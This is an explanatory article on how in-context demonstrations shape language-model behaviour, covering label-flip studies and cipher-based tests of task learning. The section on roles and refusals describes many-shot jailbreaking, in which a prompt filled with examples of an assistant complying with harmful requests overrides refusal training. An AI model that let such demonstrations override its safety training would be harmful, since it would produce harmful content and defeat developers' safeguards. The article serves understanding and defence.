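# How in-context demonstrations change model behaviour on adversarial prompts

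## Learning from examples in a prompt, and what safety training adds

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A user writes out a few solved cases and adds an unsolved one, and the model completes it in the same way. Teaching a model something new usually means training it further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. It became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3 and is now an ordinary way of using these systems. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can exploit in-context learning by filling a prompt with examples of an assistant that does not refuse.

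### Tokens, probabilities and a worked prompt

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks of characters such as whole words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model's tokens covered about 0.7 of a word on average. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software generates all of a chatbot's text by repeatedly picking a token (either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adding it to the text and running the model again.

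Consider a prompt made of words and their reversals:

```
lamp = pmal
river = revir
stone = enots
cloud =
```

Each of the first three lines is a demonstration, or shot, so this is a three-shot prompt, and the last line is the query. On its own, "cloud =" could be followed by many things, such as a definition, a line of code or a translation. After three reversed words, a fourth is much more likely. Brown and colleagues traced this ability to continue a pattern to the training text, where a single document sometimes contains a run of similar small tasks. A model trained to predict such runs can continue a new one.

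Whether the model gets "duolc" right is a coarse measure. A finer one starts from the probability that the model gives to that exact answer and takes the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

$$\text{NLL} = -\ln p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

In an invented example, the model gives "duolc" a probability of 0.001 without demonstrations and 0.5 with three, so its negative log-likelihood (NLL) falls from 6.9 to 0.7 nats. A lower NLL means a more likely answer, and zero means certainty. Each drop of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. When an answer has several tokens, their NLLs add up, so researchers often divide by the number of tokens to compare long answers with short ones.

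Demonstrations can make it clear what the user wants and still leave a model unable to do it. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 100 demonstrations of restoring reversed words, a pattern human readers spot easily, and it got 0.44% right. It did better at removing stray punctuation from between the letters of a word, going from 8% with no demonstrations to 45% with one and 67% with 100. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives text in chunks called tokens and has to work out the letters inside them. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, found that models were worse at locating a letter when the token containing it was longer. Extra spelling knowledge may not be enough either. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) compared a baseline research model with one whose token representations carried added spelling information, and both scored 0% on reversal because they kept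 writing the word forwards.

### Recognising a task or learning it

A climb from 8% to 67% looks like learning, and Brown and colleagues thought it probably was for their word puzzles, which were too artificial to appear often in training text. They took no position on whether in-context learning in general involves learning a new task from the prompt or recognising one seen in training. Later writers use *task retrieval* (or *task recognition*) for cases where the demonstrations only help the model identify a task it already learned in training, and *task learning* for cases where the model works out from the demonstrations a mapping from inputs to outputs that it didn't learn in training.

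Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, put the distinction in mathematical form. Write $x_i$ for the inputs of the demonstrations, $y_i$ for their labels and $x_{\text{test}}$ for the query. For a model that only recognises tasks,

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The left side depends on which label goes with which input, while the right side depends only on the inputs and the labels as separate groups. Shuffling the labels among the examples would not change the prediction.

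Most of the evidence comes from tampering with labels in roughly this way. If the task is to mark film reviews as positive or negative, the main variants look like this:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Label on a glowing review | What a model needs in order to follow them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | Retrieval, learning or both |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by coin toss | Retrieval, since the pairs contain no rule |
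| Abstract | "foo", every time | Learning which symbol goes with which kind of review |
| Flipped | "negative", every time | Learning strong enough to outweigh what the word means |

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested demonstrations with randomly chosen labels on six models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets (only six of them for the two largest models) and usually put 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

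Other changes reduced performance far more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered the scores of several model set-ups by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the standard scoring method. Removing the pairing of inputs with labels left the demonstrations about as useful as none at all. Min and colleagues concluded that, on a strict definition of learning, the models learned no new task from the prompt. The models used the demonstrations to identify the kind of text to expect, the possible answers and their format, and the rest came from training.

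That reading goes too far, partly because it relies on accuracy. Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the right label first, so a model can become much less sure of the right answer with no drop in accuracy. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment with log-likelihood, which is NLL with the sign reversed. Random labels lowered it in almost every case where demonstrations had helped. For the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2, log-likelihood fell by 0.51 nats on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics, making the right label about 1.7 and 2.2 times less likely on a typical item. The drop grew with the number of demonstrations and the size of the model, and Min and colleagues had tested only one model above 20 billion weights.

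Kossen and colleagues also built a task in which models had to identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. A model may have learned a general idea of author identification in training, but it could not have learned there how those two people write to each other. All but one of the models beat chance.

Demonstrations with random labels still show the model both possible answers. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) removed one of them by giving all eight demonstrations the same label. Six base models (models without chat training) of 0.8 to 8 billion weights saw eight items labelled "cat" and then a description of a dog. They chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B, the largest, still chose "dog" 42% of the time when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but never when all eight were. Labels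 can evidently control a model's output even where their correctness hardly matters, because they show which answers are available.

Pan and colleagues compared random and abstract labels on 16 datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. The abstract labels were numbers, letters or symbols, and they drew a new assignment for every test question because even "0" is associated with "negative" in training text. With random labels, which isolate retrieval, the smallest GPT-3 already scored about 10 points above chance on eight demonstrations, and bigger models or longer prompts did little better. With abstract labels, more demonstrations helped small models little but sharply raised the scores of large ones. At 16 demonstrations, the biggest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well with abstract labels as with correct ones, though the biggest LLaMA did not. Scores also rose more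 slowly with more demonstrations on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

A model can do both, and how much it relies on each depends on its size and the task. The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that they compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

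### When the examples contradict the words

Demonstrations with flipped labels contradict an association the model already has. Of the label experiments, the flipped-label one is most similar to the safety problem.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels on 16 demonstrations per class in six two-way classification tasks. They scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy well below 50% meant that a model was following the flipped ones. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while that of small models barely changed. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion weights, fell no lower than chance, so the examples could at most cancel the label words' usual meaning, not reverse it.

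Further training changed the balance. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31% with flipped labels, but the Flan-PaLM versions, which had extra training on tasks phrased as instructions, never dropped below chance. Yet the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6% when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Instruction training improved the models' ability to learn a new mapping, then, but it strengthened the hold of familiar meanings more. (The pattern is not tidy. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on instructions too, and it followed the flip better than any PaLM.)

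Wei and colleagues treated the ability to override word meanings as one that emerges with model size. Later results make this difference between small and large models less clear. Kossen and colleagues found that smaller models also shifted their predictions. However, models stayed less certain on flipped labels than on normal ones, and with more demonstrations this gap levelled off when it should have closed.

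*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% after eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% after eight with inverted labels. If the model had ignored the inversion, it would have stayed near 90%, and if it had followed the inversion perfectly, it would have scored around 10%. The actual score is close to chance, so the inverted examples disrupted the model's usual labelling without getting it to follow the inverted rule.

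Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot learn flipped labels from a few examples, in this case eight. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned flipped labels on financial news, but it needed substantially more demonstrations than it had needed to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested, some with little more than a billion weights, learned flipped labels on tasks whose answer lies in the supplied text. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), however, demonstrations alone did badly when "Yes" and "No" were swapped in a navigation puzzle, even though the puzzle also contains everything needed to solve it. Examples can outweigh a learned association, but the number needed varies a good deal, and neither model size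 nor task type predicts it reliably.

### What nonsense labels leave in place

Abstract labels such as "foo" have no prior meaning to interfere with learning, but they leave the rest of the task recognisable. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) points out that the inputs are still readable English and the prompt keeps its usual structure. A model can recognise from the reviews alone that the task is probably about sentiment, and then needs to learn only which symbol stands for which sentiment. Pan and colleagues had already acknowledged that a large model in their own experiment might be mapping the new pattern back onto concepts from training, which would make its "learning" an advanced kind of recognition.

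*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights use examples whose labels are words like "foo" and "bar". The models rely on attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. In the middle layers, about twenty heads write the class of each example sentence (pleasant or unpleasant, say) at the position of the label that follows it. When the model reaches the query, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the label from the positions where they match.

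To check that only the class of a demonstration's sentence matters, Gao and Gao replaced one sentence with another of the same class and length. This shifted the log-odds between the two labels by 0.08 nats. Replacing it with a sentence of the opposite class shifted them by 2.87 nats, which changes the odds by a factor of about 18.

The model learns the link between class and label from the prompt in a single pass, but it almost certainly learned the classes in earlier training, because a dozen short sentences could hardly teach a model what an unpleasant meal is. What looks like learning with abstract labels therefore still relies on retrieved knowledge. Separating learning from retrieval more fully requires disguising the inputs as well, which Fang and colleagues did by enciphering some of the words in them.

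### Roles, refusals and who writes the prompt

Many of the models in these experiments continue whatever text they receive. Chat models have had further training, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes how special tokens usually divide their prompts into roles. The system role holds standing instructions, the user role holds the person's messages, and the assistant role holds the model's own replies. Many systems add a tool role for material returned by a search engine or another program.

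The model learns during training how to treat the text in each role. In the training examples, the assistant obeys the system text, which never contains instructions to do something bad, so the model learns to treat system text as authoritative. The model also learns to produce assistant text, which the examples keep within set limits. User and tool text can contain anything, including mistakes, abuse and harmful requests.

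Refusal training happens in the same stage. Developers show the model suitable refusals to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), or they let it answer and reward the acceptable answers (reinforcement learning). Both methods change the weights so that a refusal becomes likely after a harmful request, which raises the NLL of the harmful answer and lowers that of the refusal. Refusing is a learned tendency, much like calling a glowing review "positive".

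A prompt may contain text from several people. The application's developer writes the system text. The user types messages and can paste in anything, including demonstrations, which are the normal way to teach a model a task. Third parties also contribute text, often without knowing it, when an assistant processes a web page or email they wrote. Role markers show which channel a passage came through, but the model still processes the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens.

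An adversarial prompt is an input meant to make a model behave against its developer's intent. Researchers measure the danger with the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests in a test set that receive a harmful answer. If 30 out of 200 requests do, the rate is 15%. The rate depends on which requests are chosen and how the answers are judged, and Ackerman and Panickssery used two other language models as judges. It also has the weakness that Kossen and colleagues saw in accuracy. The rate can stay at zero even if a harmful answer becomes a thousand times more likely, as long as a refusal remains more likely than the harmful answer. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore also track the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of fixed harmful answers.

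A trial of any defence has to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as well as attack success rate, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Ackerman and Panickssery took 200 requests that a model should refuse and 200 harmless ones that merely look suspicious from OR-Bench, a test that includes both kinds.

Refusal training and in-context learning can have opposing effects. A user who shows a model twenty support tickets sorted by one office's conventions wants it to follow the examples instead of its defaults. An attacker who writes out exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests wants the same thing. The label experiments do not settle which influence should prevail. Instruction training made PaLM rely more on the familiar meanings of labels, which should favour refusal. But *Belief Dynamics*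 found that its model adopted a persona more readily than a flipped label, and an assistant that always complies resembles a persona more than a redefined word. The attacker's examples also all show the same response, as in Liu's experiment, though one-word labels in base models are only loosely comparable to a chat model's behaviour.

With enough examples of a model complying with harmful requests, an attacker can use in-context learning to override safety training. Ackerman and Panickssery describe this as many-shot jailbreaking. A developer could in principle prevent it by training the model to ignore examples in prompts, but users could then no longer teach the model by example.

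## Substitution ciphers as a test of learning from examples

A proper test of task learning needs a task that could not have appeared in the model's training text, and there is no simple way to tell whether a task meets that condition. Researchers can search the training text for near matches, but Fang and colleagues considered this difficult and unreliable. They instead rewrote familiar tasks into a form that the training text almost certainly never contained, by replacing some of the words in ordinary test questions according to a random key and leaving the answers unchanged.

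### The key, the rule and the control

Every model has a vocabulary $V$, the fixed list of tokens it can read and write. A cipher here is a map $c: V \to V$ that gives each token a stand-in. A token can be its own stand-in, in which case nothing happens to it. The tokens that do change make up the set

$$S = \{t \in V : c(t) \neq t\}$$

and the shuffle rate is their share of the vocabulary, $r = |S|/|V|$. At a rate of 0 the text stays as it was, and at a rate of 1 every token changes. The rate counts entries in the vocabulary, not words on the page, so a single common word in $S$ can make a big difference. In one of the sample items, with a shuffle rate of 0.3, "was" became "permanent", which altered one sentence in three places.

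A bijective cipher maps tokens one-to-one. If "school" becomes "apple", it does so everywhere, in both the demonstrations and the query, and no other token becomes "apple". The token "apple" need not become "school" and can map to a different token instead. Because the map is one-to-one, it has an inverse, written $c^{-1}$.

Now take the rule that the demonstrations follow, and call it $h$. For film reviews, $h$ takes a review $x$ and returns its sentiment $y$, so $h(x) = y$. After enciphering, the model receives $x'$, which is $x$ with every token $t$ changed to $c(t)$. Applying $h$ directly to $x'$ works badly, because many of the words now mean the wrong thing. But undoing the cipher first gives back the original review, so the correct rule for the enciphered text is

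$$g(x') = h(c^{-1}(x')) = h(x) = y$$

The right answer is still a fixed function of the text in the prompt. A model may well have learned something close to $h$ in training, since many online reviews include ratings. But it cannot have learned $c^{-1}$ in training, because the key is random, so any knowledge of the key has to come from the prompt.

The non-bijective cipher is the control. It replaces the same set of tokens $S$, but draws a new stand-in from $S$ at random each time one of them appears, so "school" may become "apple" in one line and something else in the next. Because one token can have many outputs, the cipher is not strictly a map and has no inverse $c^{-1}$, so no number of demonstrations would let a model recover the original text.

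A good score on the bijective cipher alone would prove little, because the words outside $S$ survive and may give the answer away. The control leaves the same words standing in the same places. Write $R$ for the accuracy that a model gets from everything the two versions share, and $L$ for what the fixed key adds:

$$A_{\text{bijective}} = R + L, \qquad A_{\text{non-bijective}} = R, \qquad L = A_{\text{bijective}} - A_{\text{non-bijective}}$$

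Fang and colleagues use this gap, $L$, as a practical measure of task learning. The measure is valid only if $R$ is equal in the two versions and learning from the demonstrations is the only way to benefit from a fixed key.

### One set of reviews under both ciphers

Suppose $S$ has six words, and the key is loved → river, boring → copper, film → Tuesday, river → boring, copper → film, and Tuesday → loved. The table shows four invented demonstrations and a query. For the control, the stand-ins are drawn at random.

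| Original | Bijective | Non-bijective | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I loved this film | I river this Tuesday | I copper this boring | positive |
| A boring film | A copper Tuesday | A Tuesday river | negative |
| We loved every minute | We river every minute | We film every minute | positive |
| Slow and boring | Slow and copper | Slow and loved | negative |
| My sister loved it | My sister river it | My sister river it | ? |

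The query is the same string in both versions, so any difference in the answer must come from the demonstrations. Under the bijective cipher, "river" occurs in two positive reviews and no negative ones. "Copper" occurs in two negative reviews, and "Tuesday" occurs once in each kind, so it favours neither label. The evidence favours "positive", the correct answer.

Under the non-bijective cipher, "river" has occurred once, when it randomly replaced "film" in a negative review. That suggests "negative", which is wrong, and a different set of random draws would have suggested something else. The word "slow", which belongs to $R$, is unchanged in both columns and suggests a bad review in each.

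A model can answer the bijective query correctly by noticing that "river" goes with "positive", without working out that "river" means "loved". The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the model has deciphered the word.

### Choosing the swaps and the demonstrations

Language models tend to do better with tokens that were common in their training text, so a cipher that replaced common tokens with rare ones could lower accuracy for that reason alone. Fang and colleagues therefore sorted the vocabulary into ten groups of similar frequency and swapped tokens only within a group. Training corpora are usually not public, so they counted frequencies in Wikipedia. They left punctuation and special tokens unchanged, and swapped tokens that begin with a space only for others that do, which keeps the spaces between words in place.

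The control has to use the same frequency groups, or it would be harder for a reason unrelated to the key. Taken literally, the formal definition would let the control replace a very common word with a very rare one, because it draws from all of $S$. But Fang and colleagues describe the frequency groups as a design choice for their ciphers in general, so they presumably applied them to the control as well.

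Fang and colleagues chose the demonstrations with a method they call priority sampling. A model can learn what a stand-in means only if the stand-in appears in the demonstrations, and twenty reviews picked at random may well miss most of the replaced words in the query. The method depends on the number of different replaced tokens in the query, $m$, and the number of demonstrations the prompt has room for, $n$. If $m$ is smaller than $n$, the researchers pick $m$ demonstrations to cover the replaced tokens and fill the other places at random. If $m$ is larger, they pick $n$ of the replaced tokens at random and find a demonstration for each.

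In one of their sample prompts, the query is a positive film review that mentions "a major career", and the cipher has replaced "major" with "Venezuela". The first demonstration, a negative review about something sent back to the tailor for "some major alterations", also contains "Venezuela". Linking the word to that review's label would favour the wrong answer for the query, though other demonstrations in the same prompt may correct this.

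Priority sampling makes the test easier than everyday use, where nobody selects examples to match the words of the next query. With randomly chosen demonstrations, the trends were similar but less steady.

### What the models scored

The main experiment used four base models released in 2024, with 7 to 9 billion weights each: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, OLMo and Gemma 2. Two of the datasets ask for the sentiment of a text. SST-2 contains film reviews, and the Amazon set contains reviews of beauty products, with four or five stars counted as positive, one or two as negative, and three-star reviews left out. HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a description. WinoGrande asks which of two candidates fills a blank in a sentence. Guessing would score about 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on the others. Each prompt contained 20 demonstrations and the query, with no instructions. The scores are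 averages over three runs.

Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent under the non-bijective cipher, then under the bijective one, with the gap in brackets.

| Dataset (shuffle rate) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (0.5) | 58.3 → 63.1 (+4.8) | 69.0 → 73.5 (+4.5) | 67.7 → 72.7 (+5.0) | 70.5 → 74.2 (+3.7) |
| Amazon (0.6) | 64.7 → 72.3 (+7.6) | 72.6 → 77.9 (+5.3) | 77.2 → 80.2 (+3.0) | 80.8 → 85.0 (+4.2) |
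| HellaSwag (0.3) | 29.7 → 31.9 (+2.2) | 52.8 → 62.3 (+9.5) | 25.9 → 26.1 (+0.2) | 37.1 → 36.6 (−0.5) |
| WinoGrande (0.1) | 53.7 → 55.5 (+1.8) | 61.3 → 62.5 (+1.2) | 53.4 → 53.1 (−0.3) | 63.5 → 63.5 (0.0) |

On the two sentiment tasks, every model did better with a fixed key, by 3 to 8 points. Results were less consistent on the other two tasks, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Qwen's 9.5-point gain on HellaSwag was the largest in the table, but Gemma gained nothing on either task. Some of the missing gains are easy to explain. OLMo was at chance on HellaSwag under both ciphers, and a model that can't do the task can't benefit from the key. On WinoGrande, the cipher replaced only a tenth of the vocabulary, so there was little for the key to restore. Because the shuffle rate differs from row to row, the gaps can't be used to rank the four tasks by how well models learn them.

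Fang and colleagues mark 12 of the 16 gaps as statistically significant. They used McNemar's test, which looks only at the items that a model got right under one cipher and wrong under the other. The marks are best taken loosely. OLMo's 0.2 points on HellaSwag counts as significant, with a p-value of 0.000 to three places, while Qwen's 1.2 points on WinoGrande does not. Over three runs of about 1,000 questions, 0.2 points is some six answers, and six answers are too few for such a p-value. The test must have compared something other than these averages. Better evidence that the effect is real comes from its regularity. Fang and colleagues also ran three Llama models on all four datasets with six different numbers of demonstrations, and all 72 gaps were positive. (The runs share test items, so they are not 72 independent trials.)

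On Amazon reviews, the control scores run from 64.7% to 80.8%, far above the 50% expected from guessing, although there is no key to find. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) show how much meaning can survive this kind of damage. They replaced most of the content words in a passage with invented ones, keeping the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ing", and asked a model to translate it into normal English without any demonstrations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the gist of an American football story posted that same day. It got the teams wrong but reconstructed a player's season and contract from the surviving grammar and numbers.

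In a harsher version, every content word became "BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro still worked out that the passage was about federal law overriding state law, though it made up an example about cigarette packages where the original had hearing aids. The passage came from a published paper, so it may have been in the model's training data, but Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas note that no model recovered the hearing aids. These models are much stronger than the ones in the cipher experiment, and translation is a different task. Still, the result shows that a text's topic can be recoverable without any of its content words, so the non-bijective score reflects a good deal of retrieval as well as chance. This makes the absolute scores a poor measure of learning and the subtraction necessary.

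### More demonstrations, more cipher, bigger models

If the gap comes from learning the key, it should grow with the number of demonstrations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap on Amazon reviews grew from 4.7 points with five demonstrations to 7.6 with 20 and 10.1 with 50. On SST-2 it rose less steadily, from 2.6 points to 6.5. It did not grow on HellaSwag or WinoGrande, and on HellaSwag it fell from 2.5 points with five demonstrations to 0.8 with 50.

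Even on Amazon, most of the improvement did not come from learning the key. Between five and 50 demonstrations, accuracy rose by 14.8 points under the bijective cipher and by 9.4 under the non-bijective one. Extra examples evidently help a model even when the replaced words are noise, perhaps because they clarify the task and the form of the answer. Only the remaining 5.4 points depend on consistent replacements.

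The test works best at intermediate shuffle rates. At a rate of 0, the two ciphers are identical, so the accuracy gap between them must be zero. As the rate rises, accuracy under the bijective cipher falls smoothly, because there is more to decode and fewer intact words to decode it with. On Amazon reviews, the gap was widest at rates between 0.4 and 0.6. Above about 0.7, Fang and colleagues consider the task close to unsolvable for both models and people. The cipher still has a key at those rates, but almost no intact words are left to help work it out.

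Model size and chat training made less difference than one might expect. Fang and colleagues compared the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 with its instruction-tuned version and with the 70-billion-weight base model. Averaged over prompts of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 50 demonstrations, the gaps in percentage points come to:

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
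| SST-2 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Amazon | 7.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| HellaSwag | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The other two models scored higher than the small base model under both ciphers, but their gaps between the ciphers were about the same size as the small model's, except on Amazon. There, their gaps were smaller and barely grew with more demonstrations. The 70B model gained 3.4 points from the fixed key with five demonstrations and 3.7 with 50.

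The instruction-tuned result bears on safety because developers train this kind of model to refuse. The tuned Llama benefited from an unfamiliar key about as much as the untuned one. On this evidence, instruction tuning didn't make models worse at picking up arbitrary new rules, although it did make PaLM rely more on familiar label meanings. Fang and colleagues didn't test large commercial chat models, but they mention anecdotal evidence that such models may lose some of their ability to follow demonstrations.

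### Weak learning or a hard task?

Fang and colleagues argue that gains of only a few points of accuracy don't show that in-context learning of new tasks is weak. In their view, the gains are small because enciphering a task to rule out retrieval also makes it harder. They give more weight to the gains being consistently positive than to their size, which they think is likely to change with better ways of re-encoding tasks.

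The reply is fair but incomplete. With 20 demonstrations, priority sampling guarantees at best one example for each replaced word in the query, and the other words in that example are partly garbled too, so even a human codebreaker would want more text. The gap also needs to be compared with the largest gain possible. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7% on Amazon under the control, so a perfect decoder could have added only 35.3 points. The fixed key added 7.6, or about a fifth of that. For the 70B model, the largest possible gain was 22.3 points and the actual gain was 4.3, again about a fifth. By this measure, the larger model's smaller gap is not a sign of weaker learning, because the model already got more right without the key.

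A fifth is still far from solving the cipher. If the prompt contains too little information to identify the key, a bigger model should do no better, which fits the flat results across sizes. But then 50 demonstrations should have helped the 70B model more than five did, and on Amazon they barely helped. The experiment cannot show whether the models learn poorly or the task is hard, because it includes no estimate of how well an ideal reader would do with the same prompt.

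In the preprint, Fang and colleagues suspected that the gaps on HellaSwag and WinoGrande were small because those tasks are complex, so they varied the difficulty by restricting the cipher to nouns, which keeps the grammar of the sentences intact. Llama's gap fell from 2.2 to 1.5 points on HellaSwag and rose from 1.8 to 2.4 on WinoGrande. These changes are small and in opposite directions, so they neither support the suspicion nor refute it.

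The test sets are public, so the models may also have memorised parts of them in training. That would raise the score under both ciphers. Fang and colleagues answer that a random key cannot itself have been memorised, so they report differences in score and play down the absolute scores. They also concede that no design can completely separate learning from retrieval, since any learning from text draws on prior knowledge of language.

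### Gains without deciphering

A more serious problem is that a model can benefit from a fixed key without deciphering anything. In the worked example, the model only had to link "river" to "positive".

Experiments by Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* suggest that models form such links very readily. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt to LLaMA-7B, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then filled prompts with random tokens, keeping only two tokens the same on every line. Each time the pair recurred, the first token became a stronger cue for the second. Within several repetitions, the probability of the second token rose from about 0 to 0.4 when the two were adjacent. It rose to about 0.2 when they were apart, and the distance between them hardly mattered. The effect was stronger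 in larger models.

A stand-in that keeps appearing in positive reviews will therefore push the model towards "positive" by itself. The non-bijective cipher scatters stand-ins at random, so they cannot form this link. The two ciphers would then produce different results even if the model had not inferred which word each stand-in replaced. Yan and colleagues worked with older models, and nobody has measured how much of the cipher gap this mechanism explains, but it predicts a gap in the right direction and, on sentiment tasks, one that grows with more demonstrations.

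Fang and colleagues accept part of this objection. In their published version, they add a point missing from the preprint, that a model need not solve the mapping and only has to capture some relevant attribute of the replaced tokens, such as their sentiment. They also now put "deciphering" in quotation marks in the abstract. Learning that "river" is a positive word is still learning from the prompt, since the model could not have learned it from any training text. It fits the definition of task learning, and *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* argues that in-context learning as a whole meets the mathematical definition of learning. The gap is therefore still a sign of learning, but the model may have learned a handful of associations rather than the cipher's key, and the two are hard to distinguish on sentiment tasks.

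Qwen's gap was largest on HellaSwag, even though a stand-in has no steady link with any label in that task. The answer is an option number, and the correct option varies between items. But a model can also use words repeated within an item. In one sample item a man sits at a piano, and the cipher turns "piano" into "titled" in the description and in two of the four endings. A model can match the repeated word without knowing what it means, and favour an ending that mentions the same object. Under the control, each "piano" would usually become a different word, so the match would be lost. The same applies to WinoGrande, where the candidates for the blank are words from the sentence itself.

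This advantage comes from the query alone. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's results make it plausible that models can use it, because each invented word in their passages always replaced the same original (such as "phlaint" for "law"), and a model could gather clues from every place where it occurred. The flat HellaSwag and WinoGrande gaps are also consistent with this explanation, since there is no reason for an advantage within the query to grow with the number of examples. A run with no demonstrations would measure the advantage directly, but Fang and colleagues report no prompts with fewer than five. Until someone runs that test, the sentiment tasks are better evidence of learning from examples, and Qwen's 9.5 points should be treated as weaker evidence than their size suggests.

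### Looking for the key inside the model

Accuracy cannot show whether a model deciphers, so Fang and colleagues also looked at its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads a prompt. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each revising the activations from the layer below. After the last layer, a final step turns the activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this final step early, to the activations of a middle layer, which gives a rough picture of what the model would predict if it stopped there.

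For the probe they used Llama 3.1 8B and the Amazon reviews. They took the 600 most frequent nouns, verbs and adjectives in the pool of demonstrations and picked 30 at random as words to replace. In the bijective version each of the 30 had a fixed substitute, drawn from the other 570. In the control, every occurrence got a random substitute from the 570. For each replaced word they collected 15 reviews that contained it. They then applied the lens one position before each replacement, where the model is in the middle of predicting the word that comes next, and ranked the whole vocabulary by score, with the likeliest token at rank 1. The quantity they tracked is

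$$\text{rank difference} = \text{rank(original)} - \text{rank(substitute)}$$

Suppose a cipher replaces "school" with "apple". In this invented example, the model might rank "school" 40th and "apple" 900th early in the prompt, a difference of −860. By the fifteenth occurrence, it might rank "school" 300th and "apple" 50th, a difference of +250. The positive difference means the model now ranks the substitute above the original word.

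With the bijective cipher, the difference moved from negative to positive in the deeper layers as occurrences accumulated, while the control showed no trend. On SST-2, Fang and colleagues looked only at the last layer and averaged the occurrences in groups of three. The difference again rose from group to group under the bijective cipher and stayed roughly level under the control. They interpret this as a sign that the model begins to use the substitute as if it were the original, although they call the trends weak. They also tried other techniques for reading activations, including Patchscopes, but only the logit lens gave a result.

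The lens has known faults. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it systematically favours some vocabulary items over others until the end of the network, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that its top-ranked predictions in early layers are hard to trust. Neither fault matters much here. Fang and colleagues rely on the deeper layers, and at the last layer the lens matches the model's output. A constant bias towards certain words could change where the rank difference starts, but it would not make the difference increase as the prompt goes on.

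Repetition alone should improve the rank of a substituted word. In ordinary text, a word that has already appeared several times is more likely to appear again, which Yan and colleagues confirmed with a count over English Wikipedia. They argue that models learn this pattern from such text. In the bijective version of the probe, "apple" recurs while "school" never appears, so the rank of "apple" should improve even if the model has learned only that "apple" is frequent in this prompt. The control spreads its replacements over 570 words and seldom repeats one, so it removes the repetition as well as the key. A fairer control would repeat the same substitutes just as often but put them where the original words would not fit. If the rank of "apple" then improved only where "school" belongs, the model would have learned something about what "apple" stands for.

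## Where example-taught transformations succeed and where they fail

Fang and colleagues had no estimate of how well an ideal reader would have done with their enciphered prompts. In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) provide one from a much smaller experiment. They trained a tiny language model only on enciphered text and compared it with simple programs that use every example they receive.

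### A model trained only on ciphers

The model has 9.5 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as the models in Fang and colleagues' main experiment, and its vocabulary is the 26 lowercase letters. Its training prompts came from English web text without spaces or punctuation. Each enciphered letter $c_i$ stood directly before its original $m_i$,

$$c_1, m_1, c_2, m_2, \dots, c_n, m_n, c_{n+1}$$

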